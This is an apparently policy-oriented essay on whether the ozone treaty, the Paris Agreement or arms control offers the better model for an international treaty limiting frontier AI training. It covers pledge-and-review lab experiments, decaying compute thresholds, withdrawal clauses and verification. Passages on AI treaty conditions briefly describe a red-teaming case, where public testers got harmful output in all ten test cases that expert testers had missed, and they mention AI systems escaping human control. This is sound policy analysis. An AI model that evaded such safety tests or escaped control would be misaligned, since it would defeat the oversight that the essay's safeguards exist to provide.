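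Projected warming has nevertheless fallen. In 2015 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expected 3 to 3.5°C by the end of the century if countries kept their pledges. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if they did so, or 2.8°C if governments continued their existing policies. The projection based on pledges had been 2.6 to 2.8°C a year earlier, but the new targets contributed little to the improvement. A change of method accounted for about 0.1°C of it, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C.

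It is hard to say how much of the longer decline is due to the agreement. Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper during the same years, and nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the agreement.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and it rejoined in February 2021 under a new president. It gave notice again in January 2025 and left a year later. Easy exit allowed one of the largest emitters to drop its target after a change of government, but no other party has followed, and the agreement has not collapsed.

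### Does peer review change behaviour?

Laboratory experiments can compare groups that review one another's pledges with groups that do not. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had 195 students play a game in groups of five. Each player had five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Every chip a player contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group.

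If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100 chips, which was everything the group had. Once a group had passed 50, a player who contributed another red chip gave up €1 and got back only €0.45, of which €0.40 came from the lower chance of losing €20. The five players together gained €2.25 from that chip, so each wanted the others to contribute.

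The players first proposed a group target, and the middle proposal became the target. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three-quarters of the groups, players also graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6, and everyone saw the average grades. Depending on the group, they did this after pledging, between the two rounds, or at the end.

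Reviews after the pledges or at the end raised the average proposed target by about 13 chips, from 79 to 92. Pledges also rose, but contributions did not rise significantly. Groups did best when players knew that the others would grade them at the end. These groups contributed 19 percent more than groups without a review, but even this difference was only borderline statistically significant. Their average chance of disaster was 62 percent, compared with 84 percent for groups without a review.

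A high target was also a poor guide to what a group would do:

| Chips the group contributed | Number of groups | Average target | Average total pledged | Players per group who gave five chips or fewer in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 94 | 91 | 0.1 |
| 51 to 74 | 22 | 91 | 85 | 0.4 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85 | 75 | 1.7 |

The groups that were certain to fail had set targets only nine chips lower than the most successful groups had. One or two free riders were usually enough to make a group fail, because the other members saw the low contributions and cut back in the second round.

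Peer review might be even weaker among governments. The students could see exactly what everyone had given, whereas climate targets are hard to compare. In 2015 the European Union promised to cut emissions by 40 percent from 1990 levels, while the United States promised 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels. Pledges on AI could be even harder to compare if one government promised a compute limit and another promised safety tests.

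Penalties for breaking a pledge may not help if countries choose their own pledges. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, tested this with 371 participants in Singapore. Each member of a group of three chose how much to produce, and higher total production raised everyone's risk of losing their earnings for that round. The group would do best if each member produced 19.2 units, but purely selfish players would have produced 25.8 each.

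Some groups made pledges every three rounds and voted on whether to accept them. Each player could then join the agreement or stay out. In some of these groups, members who exceeded their pledges paid a fine. In others, players also rated one another, and the player with the best reputation had a tree planted in their name.

| | Average production | Players who joined | Members' pledges below their earlier production | Choices that kept the pledge |
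|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Pledges only | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, fines and ratings | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

Most players joined and kept their pledges, but they had pledged little, so production did not fall. Fines improved compliance, which was already high. A treaty that punished states for missing their own AI targets could fail in the same way, since a government could avoid the penalty by pledging only what its developers already planned to do.

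### Why self-set targets might still help

Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, argues that weak pledges can be worth accepting because they attract more countries. In talks like those over Kyoto, each government takes on a larger cut in return for cuts by others. When a country sets its own target, it gives less weight to what the others gain. If membership were fixed, pledges would therefore lead to smaller emission cuts and less investment in clean technology than such talks, and every country would be worse off.

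But membership is voluntary, and a less demanding agreement is easier to join. In Harstad's model, the extra members can more than make up for the smaller cuts. In the earlier example with rising costs, a weak treaty with 21 members added seven times as much restraint as a demanding one with three.

This advantage disappears if few countries matter or if the important ones would join anyway. Harstad suggests that a narrow agreement made sense for climate in the 1990s, when developing countries could not contribute much. By the time of the Paris talks, several had become large emitters. Frontier AI is closer to climate in the 1990s, since the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else. Under this theory, those two countries therefore have little reason to prefer self-set targets to a negotiated limit. In a 2018 summary of *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, Harstad adds that linking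 climate policy to trade could let a coalition bargain for deeper cuts without losing too many members.

In the Singapore experiment, most players joined but emissions stayed the same, which does not support the idea that wide participation will make up for weak pledges. However, Harstad expects the gain to come from growth in membership, and the experiment's groups of three left little room for that.

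In a related version of the theory, pledges take effect only if every country accepts all of them. If rejection causes delay and countries don't know how patient the others are, a country may pledge more in case a patient partner would rather wait than accept a poor offer. Lippert and Tremewan (2021) tested a simpler version with 310 participants in Auckland in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*.

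Participants played in pairs, with a new partner in each of 20 rounds. Each player had 12 units, and every unit contributed returned three-quarters of a unit to each of them. In some sessions contributions took effect immediately. In others the players pledged and then voted, and if either voted no, both received a fallback payment. The fallback was either a fixed 12 units or a random amount, 6 or 18, for each player.

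| | Average contribution that theory predicts | Actual average contribution | Pairs that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 0 | 2.6 | – |
| Vote, fixed fallback | 0–2 | 5.5 | 70% |
| Vote, random fallback known before pledging | 2–5.5 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Vote, random fallback revealed after pledging | 9–12 | 3.3 | 46% |

Players earned about 10 percent more in all the sessions with a vote, but not for the reason given in the theory. Contributions were highest when there was no uncertainty. Lippert and Tremewan think the vote let cooperative players make a generous offer without risk, since they could cancel it if their partner pledged too little. Cancelling also hurt a stingy partner more. If one player pledged all 12 units and the other pledged six, the first lost 1.5 units when the deal was rejected and the second lost 7.5.

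The Paris Agreement has no such vote, because no country can cancel its partners' targets by rejecting them. The method might suit the United States and China better. Each could propose limits on its own developers, and the limits would bind only if both governments accepted both sets. But the experiment suggests this would fail if both governments expected to win an unrestricted AI race, because each would then have a high fallback. Only about a tenth of the pairs of players agreed when both had the high fallback, compared with more than 80 percent when both had the low one.

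### Small steps and one-way targets

Paris targets are supposed to become stricter over time and never weaker. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, tested such a rule with 368 participants in groups of four. In each of five rounds, a player had 100 units, and each unit they contributed gave half a unit to everyone in the group. In half the groups, players could not contribute less than they had in the previous round. Gallier and colleagues also varied whether players made one decision per round or five smaller ones.

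| Average contribution per round | One decision | Five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions can fall | 31.5 | 59.5 |
| Contributions cannot fall | 28.7 | 58.4 |

Barring players from reducing their contributions did not help, because they started more cautiously when they could not cut back if others took advantage of them. With one decision per round, they contributed only 21 units in the first round, compared with 46 when contributions could fall. Making five small decisions instead of one nearly doubled contributions, because players could see how the others behaved before they risked more.

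For AI, this favours frequent, modest commitments over a large promise every five years. States could start by reporting training runs, then admit inspectors, and then accept a limit. It also suggests that a government might demand a very loose limit at the start if it could never get the limit raised later. The ozone treaty reduces the fear of being locked in because a tighter schedule binds all the parties, so no country has to move first and hope that others follow.

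### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

AI treaty proposals limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. But such a limit soon goes out of date. The table shows what would happen to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP if the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

| Years after the treaty starts | A permitted run is as good as an initial run of | Limit needed to keep the original strictness |
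|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

The draft's allowance of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities would have to shrink too, to about five chips after a year and less than one after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring those morally undesirable. The draft's research ban could slow the improvements behind this, but it could hardly stop them all.

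Lowering the limit each year could look like a broken promise to late movers. After three years, the limit would be just below the compute needed for the small 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier Indian example. Indian developers could by then get the same quality with about a twenty-seventh of the compute, so they would lose nothing that the treaty originally allowed. But they would see the limit fall every year, and they could never move beyond the original level of ability.

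### Who could change an AI limit?

The ozone procedure would be too slow. A proposal takes about a year to bind the parties, even if nobody waits for the next expert report. A compute threshold could lose two-thirds of its strength in that year.

If waiting would create a security risk, the MIRI draft would let the head of the treaty's technical body immediately change compute thresholds, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and any council member could veto it. The technical body could also test models trained within the limits to judge whether the limits were still low enough. A conference of all parties would review the whole agreement every three years.

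The technical body can lower the threshold quickly, but a veto would restore the old limit. Suppose it lowers the threshold because a new training method makes permitted runs dangerous. A government whose developers want to use the method could undo the change by withholding its approval for a month. The treaty could instead lower the threshold by a set amount every year unless the council agreed to stop, so that a veto would protect the stricter limit. The ozone treaty's scheduled cuts work in a similar way.

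Late movers would have little influence over these changes. Other parties could recommend amendments to the MIRI draft, but only the council led by the United States and China could adopt them. The ozone treaty lets a majority of developing countries block a tighter schedule, and an AI treaty could give states without frontier developers a similar power. The United States and China would probably never agree to let others outvote them on national security, but they might accept a rule that changes need support beyond their own.

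### How states have left earlier treaties

Tighter limits achieve little if the states they affect can simply leave. Most treaties allow withdrawal, but on different terms:

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty lapsed |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
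| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
| New START on nuclear arms (2010) | Ten years, with up to five more | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States left twice |

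Japan and the United States left military treaties when they wanted to build what those treaties restricted, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the same reason. The main worry for AI is that a country could accept a limit while it was far behind and leave as it approached the frontier. A country can also violate a treaty without leaving it. In 1992, Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had continued its biological weapons programme after joining the convention that banned it.

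The MIRI draft would make leaving very difficult. A state could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but it would have to give twelve months' notice. During those months, it would have to help inspectors confirm that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. It would have to put its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines under the council's control or make them permanently unusable. Other states could still use sanctions, sabotage or force against it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

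A state that leaves an agreement in order to race is unlikely to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues recognise that the barriers may not be enough, and suggest others that depend less on the departing state's goodwill. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that let either side shut them down permanently. Chips could also need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the most important data centres could be located in third countries. Joining on such terms would be a large risk for a government, because a rival could use the same controls to cripple its economy in an unrelated dispute.

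### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke proposes a shorter commitment with an easier exit. The agreement would limit training compute for five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions that must be met before the limit can safely rise, and the parties would have to agree on them. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

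The design borrows from the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they agreed to protect it. AI is moving too fast for governments to follow the same order, so Finke would impose the limit first and set the conditions for relaxing it later. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending its restrictions altogether.

Such conditions are hard to write. They would have to address the risk of AI escaping control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. A government could insist that AI systems pass a safety test, but a pass might be weak evidence of safety. In Finke's example, testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five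 days.

The four-month notice period is based on how quickly an outsider could catch up. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to match the largest permitted training run and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months. If the parties had to wait longer than that before resuming their own training, the outsider could catch up with or overtake them while they were still bound. The estimate will need to be revised too, because construction may get faster.

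Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Even without it, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would let a state leave after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider's approach to the frontier might count as such a change.

Developers could also prepare for an expiry date by stockpiling chips, data and unfinished projects, and they could lobby their governments not to renew. A state that wanted to race again could do so without withdrawing, by rejecting every proposed condition until the fifth year and then refusing an extension. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the limits would stay in force if the parties failed to agree.

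### Is an easy exit worth the risk?

An exit clause can persuade a cautious government to join. Suppose the government gains 1 unit if the treaty works but loses 5 if an outsider catches up while the treaty still binds it. If it thinks the chance of that loss is 30 percent, it expects to lose 0.8 units by joining. If an exit clause lets it leave in time to limit the loss to 1, it expects to gain 0.4, so it joins.

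But its partners could leave too. Suppose the same government sees a further 10 percent chance that a partner will leave in order to race, in which case it would lose 5 units. Its expected result falls from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 0.2, so it stays out after all. An exit clause therefore attracts members only if they think others will use it to protect themselves and not to race.

Finke's notice period protects the parties against an outsider better than it protects them against one another. A party could prepare for months, give notice, and begin a large training run four months later. If the others gave notice on the same day, they could start at the same time, and the race would resume without anyone having much of a lead. But governments rarely act that quickly, and an allied state might hesitate to abandon the treaty. By contrast, Japan's notice in 1934 gave its naval rivals two years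 to respond.

The parties could deal with an outsider without letting anyone leave the agreement. If inspectors or intelligence agencies confirmed that an outsider was close to the limit, a clause could raise the limit for all parties by a fixed amount while they tried to stop the outsider. The parties would still be protected against being overtaken, and inspectors could stay in their data centres. The clause would need agreed evidence and a short deadline, because a government that wanted to race might be tempted to exaggerate the outsider's progress.

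## Why did the ozone treaty succeed, and do those conditions hold for AI?

The ozone treaty combined deadlines, payments, trade bans and reviews, but it also dealt with a problem that was unusually well suited to agreement. The United States, the largest user of CFCs when the danger came to light, expected to gain from cutting its use even if no other country cut theirs. The companies that made CFCs could also sell the replacements. The treaty's terms mattered most for developing countries, which had less to gain and whose use of the chemicals was growing.

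AI shares one of these advantages, since few countries can train frontier models, but it compares badly on the other conditions. The American government does not think limits would benefit it, frontier AI has no obvious substitute, and other countries may not notice a violation in time.

### The American estimates

Four months before governments signed the treaty, Thomas Moore, a member of President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated the value of CFC limits to the United States. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987) counted only deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent 992,900 of these deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075, a benefit worth about $1.3 trillion, at a cost of at most $13 billion. A further 30 percent cut would save another 78,700 lives, and Moore thought this also looked worthwhile, though by a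 much smaller margin.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published fuller estimates after the signing. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) added cataracts, crops and fish, and included a case in which the United States acted alone:

| Billions of 1985 dollars | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide freeze on CFCs | 3,314 | 7 | 3,307 |
| The treaty's 1987 limits | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
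| The same limits, US alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

If the United States had acted alone, its benefits would have been about 65 times its costs. These figures depend on how heavily future costs and benefits are discounted. EPA used a rate of 2 percent a year, so a dollar of benefit in 50 years counted as 37 cents. At 6 percent it would count as 5 cents, but preventing cancer deaths would still be worth 12 times the treaty's cost. Moore and EPA also disagreed by a factor of about two and a half on the benefits of a 20 percent cut, but the costs were so low that this hardly mattered.

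The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks calculations of this kind largely explain American policy. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he claims only that most officials had a rough sense that the treaty offered large benefits at little cost, not that every official studied the figures. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, challenged the idea that the treaty's lesson is to use cost-benefit analysis. The timing gives that challenge some support, because the State Department and EPA were already calling for a 95 percent cut in February 1987, three months before Moore's memo.

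Reagan's government was also badly divided. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies tried to reopen the scientific debate and opposed the further 30 percent cut. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not yet have the answers, but by 24 June he had approved every option the State Department and EPA supported. The Archive calls the change something of a mystery, though it suggests that the economists' analysis must have played a major role, along with lobbying by Secretary of State George Shultz and the weakness of Reagan's conservative advisers during the Iran-Contra scandal. The analysis probably helped protect a position American negotiators had already taken.

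### Producers, substitutes and a visible harm

By one count that the Stimson Center cites, only 15 companies made ozone-depleting chemicals when concern about the ozone hole began. The largest CFC producer was DuPont, an American company, and in the 1970s one of its executives told a Senate panel that the link between CFCs and ozone loss was purely speculative. American consumers still more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in most of them. European companies faced much less pressure. The British government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a major CFC producer, and opposed similar rules.

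American companies therefore had less to lose from a treaty and had started looking for substitutes earlier. DuPont came out in favour of an international freeze in 1986, after making progress on substitutes. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the replacements would sell better if other countries had to switch too. Without a treaty, American companies also risked facing restrictions at home while foreign competitors remained free to make CFCs. The State Department expected American courts to force EPA to impose those restrictions if the talks failed. ICI changed its position later, when it also saw a market for substitutes.

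Researchers disagree about how close the substitutes for CFCs were to being ready. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, disputes the common story that they were readily available. An earlier version of the study found that after governments signed the treaty, patents on CFC substitutes rose by 400 percent and scientific articles by 500 percent, relative to molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone loss. If the substitutes had been ready, there would have been less left to invent. But DuPont changed its position before the treaty existed, so companies probably knew that substitutes were possible and wanted a guaranteed market before finishing them.

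The harm was also easy to measure and picture. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen 40 percent since 1957. Ozone loss causes skin cancer, which voters already feared. In 1987 the US Senate voted 80–2 to ask Reagan for strong action.

### What the United States could not do alone

A country can gain by acting alone without coming close to solving the problem. Sunstein cites projections of how much of the ozone layer the world would lose:

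| Year | No limits | US limits only | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

If the United States alone had restricted the chemicals, it would have delayed ozone loss, but by 2100 growth in other countries' use would have cancelled almost all of the effect. This comparison is somewhat exaggerated, because Canada, Norway and a few others also wanted strict limits. However, the European Community offered only a freeze, and the treaty's 50 percent cut was a compromise between that and the 95 percent cut the United States requested.

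Developing countries would become increasingly important sources of CFCs, and their governments had less reason to act, partly because skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin. India and China also argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90 percent of its CFCs. Both joined only after richer parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, and while the trade bans were making it costly to stay out. Other governments may have ratified late for reasons unrelated to money or threats. *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* assumes that the net benefit of joining rises over time, so some may have waited until it was high enough.

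The United States led, and industrial countries could agree, because conditions were favourable. The treaty became universal in large part because of the payments and trade bans. But rich countries would probably not have paid for the fund or restricted their own trade if they had expected to lose from the treaty.

### Why climate was harder

Sunstein applies the same test to the Kyoto Protocol, using estimates by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They expected the treaty to cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. If the United States had met its target alone, it would have paid the same and gained almost nothing. For the world as a whole, Sunstein puts the ozone treaty's net benefit at about $900 billion and Kyoto's net loss at roughly $120 billion to $240 billion.

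This comparison partly reflects how governments designed the two treaties. Kyoto's benefits looked small because it exempted developing countries and required only modest cuts from the rest. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100. For its ozone treaty figures, by contrast, the EPA assumed that many other countries would take part. Sunstein also acknowledges that a lower discount rate would greatly increase the estimated benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. He argues only that American decision-makers saw Kyoto as a bad deal.

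Greenhouse gases were also harder to limit because fossil fuels power transport, industry and homes, so negotiators could not solve the problem by persuading 15 companies to change a product. American companies mostly opposed limits, and the damage was harder to picture than skin cancer. The United States and Europe also swapped roles, with Europe now asking for stricter limits. Sunstein attributes this partly to self-interest, since Germany's emissions had already fallen by 10 percent after reunification, which made its target easy to accept.

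Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot be meaningfully applied to climate change, and that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion. Orszag and Dinan (2008) agreed with Sunstein that a global carbon tax or trading system would make emission cuts cheaper, but pointed out that it would do much less to change which countries benefit. A country that expects little damage from warming could therefore still refuse a well-designed treaty.

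*The Influence of Sovereign States Interests* (Hamel, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, supports Sunstein's emphasis on American interests. Hamel scored both treaties on how well they suited the United States and on how ambitious their measures were, and the treaty that scored higher on one also scored higher on the other. But Hamel could not isolate the effect of American interests, because there were only two treaties and they also differed in their substitutes and industries. The scores also measure what the treaties required, not what they achieved.

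### Do the leaders expect to gain from limits on AI?

A government that believed AI limits would prevent a catastrophe would find them extremely valuable under EPA's method. EPA valued a life at $3 million, so the lives of 340 million Americans would be worth about $1,000 trillion. A one-percentage-point reduction in the chance that they all die would be worth about $10 trillion in 1985 dollars, nearly three times the benefit EPA expected from the ozone treaty.

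The one percentage point is hard to estimate. EPA could estimate skin cancers from data on how ultraviolet light affects people, but no similar data connect a training run to a catastrophe. If the danger is a hoax, as President Trump has called it, the benefit is zero.

Acting alone is also less attractive for AI than it was for CFCs. American CFC cuts would have reduced the ozone loss in 2050 by a third whatever other countries did, and they gave no rival any power over the United States. A country that stopped frontier training alone might only delay the danger and lose its lead. EPA's cost estimate would have had to be 65 times higher before acting alone on CFCs stopped being worthwhile, whereas in the earlier race model a small change in the estimated risk was enough to change the leader's decision.

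American policy on AI could still change. In 1982 members of the US delegation to the ozone talks said they would not have banned CFC aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. Five years later the United States led the demand for cuts. The heads of American AI companies have asked for common standards, much as DuPont supported a freeze in 1986.

DuPont had reason to expect domestic limits on CFCs if the treaty talks failed. AI companies have less reason to expect limits from the present American government, although it sometimes intervenes. Muhammad Amir writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. If companies came to expect regular orders like this, they might prefer a treaty that also restrained their foreign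 competitors.

### How many actors can reach the frontier?

The most encouraging similarity between AI and ozone is the small number of actors. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and they depend on a few chip suppliers. Two governments could therefore begin to limit the most dangerous training, whereas a climate treaty has to change how almost every economy gets its energy. Magraw's point about the number of activities involved applies less to AI.

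But the number of capable developers may grow quickly as training becomes more efficient and open-weight models improve. Amir notes that within a year of tighter American export controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making a chip for Huawei that the controls were meant to prevent. This suggests that a treaty relying on a small group of suppliers would have to start soon, although the example involved a phone chip and does not show that the controls on AI chips failed.

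### Is there a safe substitute?

Smaller or more specialised AI models can replace frontier models for some purposes, such as translating documents or reading medical scans. But they are poor substitutes when a government wants AI to do scientific research or give its armed forces an advantage.

Dugoua's results offer some hope, because they suggest that a treaty can help create substitutes. The study's policy summary describes the ozone treaty as binding but not very ambitious, and argues that such treaties can improve the balance of costs and benefits over time. A modest limit on AI might similarly encourage companies to invest in safer designs, but it would be hard to know which designs were safer. Before anyone sells a new chemical, scientists can estimate how much ozone it would destroy, whereas tests of AI systems have missed weaknesses that members of the public found within days.

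An AI company that was good at building safe systems could profit from strict rules, as DuPont hoped to profit from CFC substitutes. Late movers would probably be suspicious of such rules. In the 1980s, European officials speculated that the United States wanted strict CFC limits because its companies had secretly developed substitutes. If an AI treaty required safety methods that only American companies had, other governments could accuse the United States of seeking a similar commercial advantage, perhaps correctly.

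### Can other countries see a violation?

CFCs mix into the air, so scientists could use measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace illegal emissions to eastern China. Training an AI model leaves no such trace. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing. Amir contrasts AI training with nuclear weapons programmes, which need rare materials and visible facilities that inspectors can examine. Intelligence agencies would probably notice preparations for the largest training runs, but smaller projects would be easy to hide unless governments agreed to closer monitoring.

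It is easier to check whether a company has stopped offering a model to the public. According to Amir, Anthropic could obey the Commerce Department's order only by switching off the suspended models for everyone, and any customer could confirm that they were off. But the company noted that rival systems could reproduce the weakness behind the order. A treaty would have to stop those systems too, including any that a government used in secret.

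### Do governments agree about the harm?

AI negotiators do not need complete scientific agreement before they start. Governments signed the ozone treaty in September 1987, six months before a panel set up by NASA confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole. EPA's 1988 estimates did not include the panel's findings.

Even so, the negotiators in 1987 had measurements of the damage and a chemical explanation from 1974. The evidence on AI is less direct. Governments can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but these tests do not show how likely a catastrophe is. Governments that worry about AI have different worries, and others dismiss the danger. The UN's new scientific panel may eventually narrow these differences, as the ozone assessments did.

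It also helped the ozone treaty that each additional tonne of CFCs did some damage, so governments could agree that less was better without knowing exactly how much was safe. An AI system may become dangerous only above some unknown level of ability, and uncertainty about such a threshold made cooperation collapse in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

### How much time is there?

The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned about CFCs 13 years before the treaty. Once formal talks began in December 1986, they took nine months, and the treaty entered into force in January 1989. This is encouraging for AI because it shows governments can move quickly when the most important ones want an agreement.

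But even that pace might be too slow for AI. If an AI treaty took the same 25 months from the start of talks to entry into force, the computing power needed for a given ability could fall about tenfold in that time at its recent rate of decline.

Governments also had time to tighten the ozone treaty's weak 1987 limits, and scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover by about the middle of this century. If an AI system escaped human control or gave one country lasting power over the others, amending a treaty afterward would be of little use.

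### Is ozone or arms control the better guide?

Supporters of an AI agreement based on the ozone treaty want governments to set tests for dangerous abilities and require developers to pass them before releasing an AI model. They hope the tests would give policymakers something definite to act on, as ozone measurements did. They also want to copy the treaty's trade measures. They would have to show that the tests are reliable and that the leading states would gain enough to impose the trade measures. They also need a plan for the United States, which pushed for the ozone treaty but could be the main target of trade measures in an AI agreement.

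Amir argues that an AI agreement can borrow the form of an older treaty even if it lacks that treaty's leverage. Amir is writing about nuclear arms control, but a similar question arises for the ozone treaty, whose parties could threaten an outsider's trade and detect its emissions. Amir would keep the declared thresholds, red lines and emergency communication of arms control. Amir thinks a pause in frontier development would fail because no government could confirm that its rivals had paused too. Amir therefore prefers limits that benefit a state whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force. The American aerosol ban of 1978 was similarly worthwhile whatever other countries did.

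If such limits serve every state's interests, Amir has to explain why military powers have resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Perhaps they want human control but also want the freedom to change their minds. Amir would also have to show that these limits address the worst dangers, since human control over weapons would not stop a company from losing control of a system during training.

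The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute follows arms control more closely, because it begins with two rival powers and monitors the equipment they would need to break the agreement. This approach suits AI because governments fear that a rival will gain a military advantage from the technology. Its supporters would have to show that inspectors can detect forbidden training without exposing too many secrets, and that both powers would rather accept limits than try to win an AI race.

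They would also need to address late movers, which might resent a lower limit as Japan did. The ozone treaty avoided much of this resentment because it restricted a chemical and left countries free to develop the industries that used it.
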